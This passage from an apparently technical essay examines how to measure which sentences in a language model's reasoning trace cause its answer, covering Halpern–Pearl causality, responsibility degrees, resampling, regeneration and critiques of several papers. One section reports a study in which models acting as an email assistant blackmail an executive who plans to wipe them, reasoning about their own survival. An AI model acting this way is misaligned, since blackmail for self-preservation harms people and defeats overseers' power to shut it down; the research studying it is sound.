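Under the 2005 definition, a researcher would draw arrows from A and from B in both situations, so a reader of the graph could not tell the two situations apart. The 2015 definition separates them, but in the first situation the cause is a pair of sentences, and a pairwise matrix has no cell for a joint cause. Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under the 2005 one. He does not claim that either definition is correct, only that examples can show a definition to be useful.

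The 2015 definition also explains why the usual scores disagree about early preemption. Masking a sentence in a fixed text freezes all the other sentences. Resampling freezes only the sentences before the source and lets the model rewrite everything after it. The definition allows any choice between these two. In the early-preemption case, B was actually absent, so a researcher can hold it absent, remove A, and see the answer disappear, so A is a cause even though resampling gives it a score of zero.

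Late preemption requires extra variables. In the rock story, the model with only two throws and a bottle makes Suzy and Billy symmetric, so both definitions treat them alike. Halpern and Pearl add a variable for whether each rock hits. The same can be done on paper for the trace, with R_A for the model reading the answer from A and R_B for reading it from B:

R_A = A, R_B = 1 only if B = 1 and R_A = 0, T = max(R_A, R_B).

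In the actual run, R_B is 0. If we hold it at 0 and remove A, the answer is lost, so A is a cause. Holding variables at their actual values never makes the answer depend on B, because R_A is 1 with or without B. Halpern and Pearl conclude that a claim of preemption requires some variable whose value depends on which cause was the actual one. In a court case, this could be the side from which a bullet entered the body.

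Freezing can also mislead. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there. If the poison is held fixed, survival depends on the antidote, so all versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of survival. Most people would not, since nobody would have added poison without it. A slip and its correction have the same structure. If a trace contains "20 digits" followed by "subtract one for the leading zero", deleting the slip leaves the correction with nothing to correct, which may make the right answer less likely and give the slip a positive leave-one-out score. Halpern's remedy is to disregard contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened, but applying it to traces requires deciding which edited traces are normal.

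### Degree of responsibility

These definitions only sort events into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number. If X is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on X. If X is not a cause, the degree is 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In an election won by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is decisive already and has a degree of 1. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, cites evidence that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility.

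When a trace contains m copies of a fact, each copy becomes decisive only after the other m − 1 are removed, so each gets a score of 1/m. When the target requires every sentence in a set, each sentence gets 1. Sentence 59 of the base-16 trace, which confirms the recomputed decimal value, combines the two patterns. If it requires sentence 58 and any one of the five earlier statements of 419,430, then sentence 58 gets 1 and each of the five statements gets 1/5.

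Support for a target comes in degrees, so a researcher has to choose how large a drop makes a sentence decisive. This choice changes the degree of responsibility only slightly when the previous section's formula is applied to six copies, each of which the model uses with probability 0.9. If the required drop is 0.5, the other five copies must be removed before a sentence becomes decisive, and each sentence gets 1/6. If the required drop is 0.05, removing four is enough, because removing one of the last two copies lowers support by 0.09, and each sentence gets 1/5. Either threshold would erase every arrow from these copies in a leave-one-out graph, where each sentence scores 0.000009.

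For copies, the degrees add up to 1 and match equal shares of credit, but the degrees of three jointly required sentences add up to 3. Another objection, from *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), is that the measure depends only on the size of the smallest group through which a member can make a difference, not on how many such groups it belongs to. Suppose that sentence 3 gives the answer outright, and that sentences 1 and 2 give it only when combined. Eliminating the answer means removing sentence 3 and one of the other two. All three sentences therefore get 1/2, although sentence 3 belongs to both of the groups whose removal eliminates the answer and each of the others belongs to only one.

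The number also depends on the causal model. Suzy's throw has a degree of 1/2 if the model contains only the throws and the bottle. If the model also includes which rock hit, and allows the contingency in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still misses, her degree is 1. If the model excludes that contingency as unreasonable, her degree is 1/2 again. When the situation is uncertain, Chockler and Halpern average the degree over the possible situations, weighted by their probabilities, and call the result the degree of blame. A researcher could do the same after assigning a probability of 1/2 to symmetric overdetermination, 1/4 to the language model having used only A, and 1/4 to its having used only B. Sentence A would then get 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 1/2, and so would B.

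### What a trace does not supply

All of these definitions assume a causal model with known variables, known equations and a fixed range of values for each variable. For a trace, the language model can largely replace the equations, because it can compute the outcome for any set of masked sentences. The range of values is harder to fix, because the alternatives to a sentence include no text, a paraphrase, an unrelated remark and a false statement. Both Halpern–Pearl definitions require only that some alternative value changes the outcome. If every possible text is allowed, then even "Let me think" is a cause of the right answer, because a researcher could change the answer by replacing it with "The answer is known to be 7".

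An example Halpern discusses shows how sensitive the 2005 definition is to this choice. In a vote of 17 to 2, the two losing voters are not causes of the winner's victory. If a third candidate is on the ballot but gets no votes, those two voters become causes, even though everyone votes the same way. This is because if eight of the winner's supporters switched to the third candidate, the count would be 9 to 2 to 8, and one losing voter could then produce a tie by also switching to the third candidate. Under the 2015 definition the two voters are not causes in either case, but that definition still depends on which alternatives are allowed for the source itself. A score based on deletion and a score based on replacement can therefore differ for the same sentence without either being wrong.

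The other obstacle is the number of contingencies to search. Each additional sentence doubles the number of contexts in which a researcher would have to test a source. For the last sentence of a 144-sentence trace, that number is 2¹⁴² for each source, or about 5.6 × 10⁴². Halpern shows that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The same question for a set of events under the 2005 definition is harder still.

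Mueller suggests a test that takes less compute: besides removing a component when it is active, a researcher can insert it when it is absent and check whether the effect appears. If two sentences are each sufficient, the answer is unsupported when both are absent, and adding either one restores it, so one extra run per sentence finds both. Removal finds the members of a jointly required set. But the two tests together can still miss a cause that belongs to a mixed structure. Suppose sentence 59 needs sentence 58 and any one of five copies, including sentence 32. Removing sentence 32 changes nothing because the other copies remain, and inserting it alone changes nothing because sentence 58 is missing. Sentence 32 passes the NESS test only in a set such as {32, 58}, which neither test covers, and finding a practical way to search for such sets is a separate problem.

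### Which sentence did the model use?

Removing text cannot distinguish symmetric overdetermination from late preemption, so the variable that Halpern and Pearl ask for has to come from inside the model. Attention is an obvious candidate. If the answer tokens attend strongly to A and barely to B, that suggests, but does not prove, that the model read the answer from A.

Attention weights alone are weak evidence for this because they do not show what information a position holds or whether the output depends on it. In the made-up trace, the internal states at B may contain the number 19 taken from A, so a model that attends strongly to B could be reading A indirectly.

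The 2015 definition suggests an experiment based on this observation. A researcher would run the full trace and record what the answer tokens receive from each of the two sentences. They would then block A while holding B's contribution at its recorded value, so that B can't act as a backup, before doing the reverse. Ideally, the results would separate the possibilities as follows.

| Block A, hold B's contribution | Block B, hold A's contribution | Interpretation |
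|---|---|---|
| answer lost | answer survives | the model used A, and B was a backup |
| answer survives | answer lost | the model used B, and A was a backup |
| answer survives | answer survives | the model used both, and each was enough |
| answer lost | answer lost | each contributed something that the answer needed |

No published study appears to have done this with sentences in a reasoning trace. Mixing A into B remains a problem, because B's recorded contribution can include A's content and make a backup look like an independent cause.

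Research on network components provides a precedent. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair, in which removing one part of a language model changes the output little because another part compensates. They describe it with a toy equation,

y = x + f(x, u),

where u is the input, x is one component's contribution and normally equals u, and f is a later component's contribution. In the self-repair case, f is 0 as long as x = u, and f becomes u otherwise. Setting x to 0 therefore leaves y at u, and the total effect of x is zero. If f is held at its normal value of 0, however, setting x to 0 also brings y to 0, which shows that x had been doing the work.

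Mueller classifies this effect as preemption, along with the "backup heads" that other researchers found, which are attention heads that take over when the usual ones are disabled. Mueller also writes that simple ablation would find the active component and miss only the backup. This conflicts with the paper's own rock-throwing example, in which the bottle breaks just the same without Suzy's throw. Ablation finds the active component only if the backup compensates incompletely or the researcher prevents it from responding.

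There was less evidence for symmetric overdetermination when Mueller wrote in 2024. Redundancy was common in trained networks, but nobody had shown a group of components in a large language model that produced the same effect whether some or all of them were active. The contributions of redundant components usually added up, so each still had a measurable effect. Mueller proposes deliberately building small models that contain overdetermination and preemption. Such models would also be useful for trying the test with held contributions, since the researcher would know in advance which source the answer came from.

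## Regeneration: when the model writes the removed content again

Resampling removes the source sentence and every later copy of it, because it cuts the trace before the source. But the model then writes a new continuation, and it can state or derive the same content again a few sentences later. *Thought Anchors* checks that the replacement differs in meaning from the source, but this check covers only the sentence at the source's position.

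Sentence 38 of the base-16 trace, which gives 2¹⁹ as 524,288, is a likely example. If the model writes "Let me think about powers of two" instead, it will probably still work out 2¹⁹ before it places 419,430 between two powers. No other sentence in the original trace states the value, so a researcher has nothing else to mask. This is early preemption, and the backup is the model's tendency to produce the value when the calculation requires it.

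A simple formula shows how much regeneration can hide. Let p₁ be the probability of the target when the trace contains the content, p₀ the probability when it does not, and r the probability that the continuation restores the content in time. If restored content works as well as the original, the resampling score is

p₁ − [r·p₁ + (1 − r)·p₀] = (1 − r)(p₁ − p₀).

With p₁ = 0.9, p₀ = 0.1 and r = 0.9, the content makes a difference of 0.8, but the score is 0.08. A score that small is hard to distinguish from sampling noise with 100 continuations on each side. It is still a correct estimate of what changes when the model writes something else at that point. It misleads only readers who take it to measure how much the target depends on the content.

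### Resilience

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address regeneration in *Thought Branches*, a follow-up to *Thought Anchors*. They measure a sentence's resilience, which is the number of times its content comes back before it stays away. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the trace before the sentence and let the model write a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the original, using the cosine similarity of their vectors.
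3. If the similarity is above a threshold, add one to the count, cut the trace at the matching sentence and resample from there.
4. Stop when the closest sentence falls below the threshold, or after a maximum number of rounds.

If the content returned with the same probability r in every round and there were no maximum, the average count would be r/(1 − r). That is 1 for r = 0.5, 4 for r = 0.8 and 9 for r = 0.9.

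Macar and colleagues then use the rollouts (sampled continuations) from which the content has disappeared to define a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance:

D(outcomes when no sentence from the source's position onwards resembles it ‖ outcomes when the source is kept),

where D is the KL divergence. Their baseline score, counterfactual importance, has the same form but requires only the sentence at the source's position to be different.

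Macar and colleagues tested both scores on a scenario in which the model plays an email assistant at a company. It learns from the emails that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. For each of four models (a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528), they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. They used one language-model prompt to sort the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, and another to sort the sentences by function.

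Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about 1 to 4 rounds. Under the constant-r formula, that corresponds to a return probability of 0.5 to 0.8, so even the easiest type of sentence to remove came back at least half the time. The counterfactual++ importance of these sentences was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan or identified the affair as leverage scored higher. The baseline score was roughly uniform across sentence types, which is what regeneration would produce if the most important content was also the most likely to return.

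Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation statements work more like rationalisations than causes of the blackmail, though they don't treat this as proof that self-preservation plays no part inside the model. The small values alone are weak evidence for that conclusion, because every trace ended in blackmail, and a sentence that comes after the model has settled on its plan will have a small effect whatever its content. In a separate test, inserting self-preservation statements at various points barely changed the blackmail rate, which is more convincing evidence.

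### Problems with the stricter score

Rollouts that never mention the removed content may also differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Suppose that after the cut, a model works carefully in 80% of rollouts and hastily in 20%. Careful rollouts reach the right answer 90% of the time, and 95% of them contain a certain remark that has no effect on the answer. Hasty rollouts reach the right answer 50% of the time, and 20% of them contain the remark.

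| Rollouts used | Share that are careful | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| all | 80% | 82% |
| only first attempts without the remark | 20% | 58% |
| cut at the remark and resample, up to 10 attempts in all | 62% | 75% |
| the same, with no limit on attempts | 80% | 82% |

Discarding every rollout that contains the remark makes the remark's absence appear to lower accuracy by 24 percentage points. The repeated cutting in *Thought Branches* does better because it keeps the reasoning that led up to the remark, so a careful continuation can stay careful. But the limit on attempts removes the traces in which the content is most persistent, which are mostly careful, and this leaves an error of 7 points in this example. The example also assumes that a continuation stays careful or hasty after each new cut, which may not be true of real models.

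Selection is harder to avoid when the answer does require the content. In most rollouts of the base-16 problem that never mention 419,430, the model either used another method, such as counting the bits of each hexadecimal digit, or failed. The accuracy of these rollouts shows how well the model does with other methods, and it may be high even if the original method depended entirely on the number.

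The score also depends on how researchers decide that content has returned. Macar and colleagues set the threshold at the median cosine similarity, so about half of the compared pairs fall above it, however similar the pairs are overall. Their search takes the closest sentence in the whole continuation, so long continuations have more chances to produce a false match. If an unrelated sentence had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a continuation of 100 sentences would contain at least one false match 63% of the time. Sentences early in a trace could therefore appear more resilient than later ones. The search can also miss a fact that the model derives again in words unlike the original.

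Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation required as the main limitation. If the content returns with probability 0.9, each usable rollout takes ten attempts on average. A trace of 144 sentences with 100 usable rollouts per sentence then requires 144,000 continuations. They expect that choosing which positions to resample most would reduce the computation substantially.

### Advantage and logical necessity

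Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, argue for measuring a step's advantage, a concept from reinforcement learning, instead of trying to remove the step's content. The advantage is the probability that the model reaches a given answer after writing the step, minus the same probability just before the step. The earlier probability averages over everything the model might write next, including the same step again.

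They illustrate the consequence with a thought experiment in which a model evaluates the Boolean expression "(true or false) and true". They assume the model is strong enough to solve it from any point in its reasoning. The step "true or false is true" is logically necessary, in the sense that the model would probably have answered wrongly if it had written "false" there. But the chance of a correct answer is 1 both before and after the step, so the step's advantage is zero.

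The earlier formula extends to this case. Let q be the probability that the model immediately writes an equivalent step, and let r be the probability that it restores the content later if it hasn't done so immediately. The table uses q = 0.5, r = 0.8 and p₁ − p₀ = 0.9, with all three measures taken as differences in probability so that they are comparable.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
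| Advantage | (1 − q)(1 − r)(p₁ − p₀) | 0.09 |
| Resampling with a different replacement | (1 − r)(p₁ − p₀) | 0.18 |
| Content absent throughout | p₁ − p₀ | 0.90 |

Du and colleagues do not regard zero advantage for a necessary step as a flaw, because the step makes the model no more likely to reach its answer than it already was. Zero advantage is reasonable for finding where a trace could have gone differently, but it is a serious limitation for a dependency graph, which would have no arrow from the value of the subexpression to the answer that uses it. Du and colleagues also point out that scores requiring a different replacement become very noisy when the model is nearly deterministic. If 98 of 100 replacements repeat the original step, only two rollouts are left to estimate what happens without it. Requiring the content to be absent from the rest of the trace can only reduce that number.

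They used 180 problems from six mathematics benchmarks, with ten responses per problem from each of three Qwen3 models. They sampled 50 continuations at every step and called a step consequential if it changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 0.1, with at least 95% confidence. For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode off, 1.8% of steps were consequential on held-out problems from five of the benchmarks and 2.3% on the sixth. The share was lower with thinking mode on.

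In one trace, a remark that the setup might contain an error changed nothing, while a similar remark about the coordinates of one point raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues tested whether other language models could find the consequential steps by reading the text. They scored the results by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.02 for a random one here. Models they trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on held-out responses with wrong answers, where noise in the labels limits the score to about 0.6. On responses with correct answers, the same models reached only 0.065 to 0.10, against a limit of 0.51 to 0.64.

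Du and colleagues take this as evidence that the text shows only part of a step's importance. Regeneration may explain some of the gap, because a reader who sees that a solution needs a calculation still can't easily tell whether the model would redo it if it were removed. In a correct solution to a problem that is easy for the model, this could apply to most steps.

### How often models recover

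The formulas above don't determine how large r is in practice. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) provides indirect evidence. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata took traces from nine open-weight models on problems that all nine had solved, including 600 in mathematics. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and altered it in one of seven ways. The same model then wrote eight continuations. The table shows how much longer or shorter the traces became for two of the models, excluding the inserted text.

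| Intervention | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| another model adds a correct step | +1% | +8% |
| another model paraphrases the whole trace so far | −62% | −44% |
| random characters make up a third of the last step | +6% | +6% |
| a Wikipedia paragraph replaces the last step | +54% | +167% |
| another model adds a wrong step | +10% | +16% |
| another model adds a false mathematical fact | +15% | +18% |
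| the start of reasoning on another topic replaces the last step | +22% | +35% |

Von Recum and colleagues count a model as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations are correct. By that standard, recovery was near-perfect in most cases for all seven interventions. It was lowest after paraphrasing on the mathematics problems, and generally lower for cuts early in the trace and for the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In a separate test on logic problems, the researchers inserted wrong steps 30% of the way through the trace. After one wrong step, eight of the models still answered correctly 94% to 99.8% of the time, and the smallest did so 63% of the time. After five wrong steps with reasoning in between, the eight models answered correctly 85% to 99% of the time, and the smallest 46%.

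These rates do not directly measure r. A correct answer does not show that the model regenerated the lost content, because it may have reached the answer another way. Most of the interventions also leave the earlier steps in place, so the model can recover by reading those steps as well as by rewriting what was lost. The test used only problems that every model had solved, which makes recovery more likely. But solving a problem once does not guarantee solving it in five of eight attempts, so some of the failures might have happened without any intervention.

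A test in which one model continued another's trace gives better evidence that the backup is a disposition of the model, because the recovery rate varied with the model that continued the trace. QwQ-32B recovered in 97% to 99% of cases, regardless of which of three models had written the first 30% of the trace. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered in only 65% to 68%, even when it continued a trace by QwQ-32B.

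The style of the text also matters. Models often reacted to an intervention with an expression of doubt such as "Wait, no", and the frequency of doubt returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the existing trace removed such expressions, and the model continued in the same confident style. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after an unrelated opening raised recovery at the earliest cut by 20.5 percentage points, averaged across models. A sentence's resampling score could therefore change with the tone of the surrounding text, even if its content and role in the argument stayed the same.

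The model may also correct text from outside more than text it could have written itself. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the next few words in about 25% of cases, compared with 11% for insertions resampled from the model. On mathematics problems the order was reversed, with 9% for handwritten insertions and 32% for resampled ones, so recovery rates from one kind of edit or task may not apply to another.

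Models also differ in how they respond when much more of the reasoning is removed. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, studied tasks in which a model calls software tools over several conversation turns. They deleted all the reasoning from earlier turns but kept the model's actions and their results. Across eight models, the change in success rate ranged from a loss of 51.3 percentage points to a gain of 3.9, and model size did not explain the differences. Some models compensated for the deletion, while others repeated calls in loops or failed without visible signs of trouble. Because the actions and results remained available, this experiment also combines regeneration with reading from what is left.

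### Probes trained on resampling scores

Resampling takes hundreds of rollouts per prompt, so researchers have looked for a substitute. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (ICML 2026) describes probes (small classifiers) that predict a sentence's resampling importance from the model's internal activations. Once trained, a probe replaces those rollouts. The paper also argues that because the activations contain this information, the importance scores reflect real properties of the model's computation rather than artifacts of the measurement.

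If a probe can predict the scores, they are not just noise, but this doesn't show that they measure how much the answer depends on the content. The probability that a model will restore lost content is a property of the model, so its activations may well encode it. A probe that perfectly predicted advantage would assign zero to the necessary step in the Boolean example, as the rollouts do. Training the probe on counterfactual++ importance would correct for regeneration, but the probe would then learn the effects of selection and the similarity threshold.

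Nikankin and colleagues avoid regeneration by training their probes on different labels. They delete steps from a trace and prompt the model for its final answer before it can write the missing steps again. They label a step important if it remains after they have removed every step the model can do without. Their probes distinguish important from removable steps with at least 80% accuracy. Redundancy still affects these labels, because when two steps carry the same information, the procedure can remove one and label only the other important.

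## Redundant or unused: what a near-zero score can mean

When every step in a trace scores near zero, it is tempting to conclude that the model did not use its reasoning. The argument runs as follows:

1. Removing any single sentence leaves the answer unchanged.
2. If the model had used a sentence, removing it would have changed the answer.
3. Therefore the model used none of the sentences.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but the second is false when sentences are redundant, because a copy can stand in for a sentence the model used.

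In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) describe Claude Opus answering a multiple-choice question about a man with bladder cancer who develops tinnitus after chemotherapy. The first step of its reasoning infers from the symptoms that the drug was cisplatin. The second says that cisplatin forms adducts with DNA and picks option D. The model still answers D when either step is removed, so Basu and Chakraborty call the reasoning decorative. But both steps name cisplatin, so the model could get the drug's name from whichever step remains. It might also infer the drug from the question, or it might have ignored both steps. Removing one step at a time can't distinguish between these explanations.

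### Removing one step from a correct trace

The same ambiguity affects the counts of critical steps in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, where a step is critical if removing it flips the answer. The steps are short passages of at least about 12 words, and all come from traces that reached the correct answer.

| Model | MATH-500 steps tested | Critical | GSM8K steps tested | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
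| DeepSeek-R1 | 743 | 62 (8.3%) | 698 | 0 (0.0%) |
| QwQ-32B | 2,604 | 3 (0.1%) | 1,240 | 38 (3.1%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,416 | 7 (0.5%) | 248 | 11 (4.4%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 3,744 | 8 (0.2%) | 856 | 76 (8.9%) |
| All four | 8,507 | 80 (0.9%) | 3,042 | 125 (4.1%) |

DeepSeek-R1 accounts for 62 of the 80 critical steps on MATH-500. Without it, 18 of 7,764 steps (0.2%) are critical. DeepSeek-R1's correct traces average about 21 steps, so the 62 could come from as few as three traces in which every removal failed, perhaps for a reason unrelated to the missing step.

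The paper is unclear about which system gave the answers. According to one appendix, the test reused the prompt that makes the reasoning model answer immediately, with the note "(one step has been removed)" added. Another appendix describes critical steps as those that flip the judge's answer, and "judge" in this paper usually means GPT-4o-mini, a separate model that does not write long reasoning. If GPT-4o-mini answered, the counts show how much text an outside reader needs and are not evidence about what the reasoning model used. In either case, the note tells the answering model that a step is missing, and the model might try to fill the gap.

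The final answer probably also stayed in the text. The paper mentions no attempt to remove it, and a related experiment suggests it was easy to find. For 120 correct MATH-500 traces per model, the paper compares how often different parts of the trace are enough for a correct answer. With QwQ-32B, the last 5% of the trace was enough every time. With DeepSeek-R1, the last part was enough at least 96% of the time, however short it was. The opening part had to include at least half of the steps to be enough 75% to 85% of the time.

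These results make the low counts for QwQ-32B almost inevitable. Deleting a step from the first 95% of a trace leaves an ending that is enough by itself to give the answer, even if the deleted step helped produce that ending. The removals therefore test whether a reader who can already see the conclusion still needs the step. To test the earlier steps, a researcher would have to delete every statement of the answer or cut the trace before the answer first appears.

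The model's ability to solve a problem without the trace could also produce low counts. The paper's main measurement is the smallest k for which the model answers correctly when forced to answer after only the first k steps of a trace. The median k was 1 in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. In one trace about the domain of log x², the first of 86 steps was enough. But the paper didn't test k = 0, so the models may have been able to solve many of these problems from the question alone.

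A comparison between readers supports this explanation. On average, Qwen3-30B-Thinking could answer from its own MATH-500 traces without the last 91% of the steps, while GPT-4o-mini could do without the last 31% of the same traces. The paper attributes the gap to Qwen3 being better at reading its own style, but Qwen3 may instead be able to solve more of the problems without much written help. If the opening step had contained the whole solution, GPT-4o-mini should usually have found it there.

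The traces also show some evidence of redundancy. In one of the paper's tests, a rule stopped the reasoning as soon as the last number in two consecutive steps was the same. This cut DeepSeek-R1's text by 68% but lowered its accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model routinely restates intermediate results before the final calculation. Each restatement makes the original statement of the result safer to delete.

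None of this contradicts the paper's definition of redundancy, under which a step is redundant if the model no longer needs it to reach the answer. The paper explicitly separates this from whether writing the step served no purpose, which the counts don't measure.

### Necessity, sufficiency and SLRC

Basu and Chakraborty add a second measurement to single removals. They had 16 models reason step by step on up to six tasks and split each response into sentences. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share that bring back the original answer when the model sees only that sentence. They combine the two into a score called Step-Level Reasoning Capacity:

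SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

A score of 1 means that every sentence is necessary and none is enough alone. Basu and Chakraborty interpret this as a sign of genuine reasoning, and a score near 0 as a sign that the answer does not depend on the reasoning. The table shows necessity and sufficiency percentages for SST-2, where the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and for GSM8K.

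| Model | SST-2 necessity | SST-2 sufficiency | SST-2 SLRC | GSM8K necessity | GSM8K sufficiency | GSM8K SLRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 0.869 | 87.5 | 1.7 | 0.860 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 0.000 | 8.8 | 80.3 | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 0.004 | 3.6 | 93.4 | 0.002 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 0.034 | 1.4 | 90.9 | 0.001 |

Suppose that a trace contains two full copies of a fact, that the answer requires this fact, and that the model has no other source for it. Removing either copy changes nothing, so necessity is 0. Either copy alone gives the answer, so sufficiency is 1, and SLRC is 0 × (1 − 1) = 0. Two sentences that the model ignores because it can answer from the question get the same three values. Redundancy produces low necessity and high sufficiency, and the formula lowers the score for both.

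Imperfect copies also score close to zero. If the model uses each of two copies independently with probability 0.9, removing one lowers the success rate by 0.09, and one alone is enough 90% of the time. Treating these values as necessity and sufficiency gives an SLRC of 0.09 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.009.

The two measurements lack a baseline. Sufficiency is the average of the value function v({i}), the support when sentence i is the only one available. The sentence's own contribution is v({i}) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the support from the question with no reasoning. The baseline matters a lot on SST-2 because the prompts for both tests still include the review. GPT-5.4 can classify "very, very slow" as negative from those words alone, whichever of its five sentences of analysis it also sees.

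The same point casts doubt on the figures for o4-mini. The model still had the review and only two labels to choose from, yet it recovered the original answer only 1.6% of the time, while guessing would recover it about half the time. Basu and Chakraborty also shuffled the sentences without removing any, and the answer changed in 91% of cases. A competent classifier would be unlikely to switch labels that often just because the sentences were reordered.

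More likely, many of o4-mini's replies contained no label that the scoring program could read. If the program counted such replies as different from the original answer, they would raise necessity and lower sufficiency. A model that returned nothing would then get the highest possible SLRC. Basu and Chakraborty report a related error on AG News, where models sort news articles by topic. Correcting the program that reads the answers raised Claude Opus's accuracy from 27% to 86% and lowered its necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

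Basu and Chakraborty conclude from the contrast between models that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models depend on their reasoning. They also cite two DeepSeek-R1 models with a necessity of more than 90% on GSM8K. These models share o4-mini's implausible results on only some tasks. On SST-2, both recovered their original answer from a single sentence only 40% to 44% of the time, which is again below chance. The raw replies would need checking before the contrast could be strong evidence for the conclusion.

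Another of their experiments gives better evidence about redundancy. They wrote short reviews with either a single cue or conflicting cues, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. Necessity was higher with conflicting cues, rising from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. When a review has one cue, every sentence of the analysis is likely to repeat the same verdict. When the cues conflict, different sentences support different verdicts, so one is less able to replace another. The models whose answers seemed not to depend on their reasoning for ordinary reviews therefore depended on it more when it contained less repetition. Part of the increase could be because mixed reviews are nearly balanced between positive and negative, so any change to the prompt is more likely to change the answer.

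### The redundancy bound

Basu and Chakraborty recognise that redundant reasoning would look decorative in their test, and they offer a mathematical argument against this explanation. Suppose that a trace contains k independent routes to the answer, each sufficient alone. Removing one step can disrupt at most one of them, a share of 1/k. They infer that

necessity ≤ 1/k, and therefore k ≤ 1/necessity.

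For GPT-5.4 on SST-2, necessity is 0.1%, so the formula gives k ≤ 1,000, which allows any number of routes up to 1,000, including two. Basu and Chakraborty reverse the inequality and read the result as k ≥ 1,000. They then reject redundancy as an explanation because no model could plausibly have 1,000 separate routes to a verdict on a film review. GPT-5.4 wrote about seven steps per review, which could not contain 1,000 separate routes, but the formula does not require that many.

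The bound is also much looser than it looks, because it is based on disrupted routes rather than changed answers. A ten-sentence trace might contain two complete routes of five sentences each. Removing any sentence disrupts one route, but the other still leads to the answer. The answer changes in none of the ten tests, so necessity is 0 rather than 1/2. Two complete routes are therefore enough to explain any necessity score of zero.

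Necessity would equal 1/k if the model picked one of the k routes at random and could not switch when a step was missing. The routes would then not be redundant, because none could serve as a backup for another.

Redundancy can explain a score slightly above zero just as easily as a score of zero. With about seven steps in each of roughly 400 to 500 reviews, a score of 0.1% means that about three of some 3,000 removals changed the answer. This could happen if all but about three steps had a backup, and for GPT-5.4 on SST-2 the obvious backup is the review itself.

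The bound is more useful when necessity is high. One of the DeepSeek-R1 models has a necessity of 91% on GSM8K, which gives k ≤ 1.1, so a typical trace can have only one route. When steps score low, the bound cannot exclude redundancy. Basu and Chakraborty's information-theoretic version cannot exclude it either, because it relies, like RISE, on conditional mutual information, which is zero for an exact copy.

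### When reasoning helps but no step is necessary

Kimi-K2.5's results on GSM8K look like a clear sign of redundancy. Basu and Chakraborty report an accuracy of 96% with reasoning and 2% without it, but removing a single step changed the answer only about 1% of the time. Taken at face value, this means the model depends heavily on its reasoning as a whole but not on any single step. Two copies of a fact produce the same pattern, since removing both has a large effect but removing either one alone has none.

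Basu and Chakraborty, who call this pattern scaffolding, instead think that the structure of step-by-step reasoning helps the model while the content of the steps hardly matters. A researcher could compare the two explanations by keeping the structure and replacing the content, for example with equally long reasoning about another problem. If accuracy stayed high, the model would be relying on the structure. If accuracy fell sharply, the model would need the content, and the low necessity would point to redundancy.

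However, the 94 points may not be real. On SST-2, Kimi-K2.5 scored only 3% when it had to answer directly, although guessing would give about 50%. To be wrong 97% of the time on a two-way task, a model would have to recognise the correct label and state the other one. Much more likely, the replies were empty, cut off or otherwise unreadable. Basu and Chakraborty tried three direct prompts with increasingly strict format instructions, got 0% on both tasks, and concluded that the format was not to blame. But readable guesses should not have scored 0% on SST-2, so this result strengthens the suspicion that the replies were unreadable.

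The single-sentence test gives similar evidence. When Kimi-K2.5 saw a GSM8K problem and one sentence from its solution, it recovered its answer 91% of the time. Its solutions averaged between five and six sentences, most of which would not contain the final result, so it is hard to believe that one arbitrary sentence really raised recovery from 2% to 91%.

DeepSeek-V3.2 is a more believable case. On GSM8K, reasoning raised its accuracy by 55 points, and about 4% of its steps were necessary. GSM8K answers are numbers, so a low score without reasoning is not suspicious as it would be on a two-way task. But a single sentence was enough to recover the answer 93% of the time, which suggests that the model may have solved the problem again in its reply. The scoring program takes the last number in the reply, so it would accept an answer that followed new reasoning. If the model did solve the problem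 again, that would explain the low necessity, and redundancy between the original sentences might have little to do with it.

### Scoring a step in two contexts

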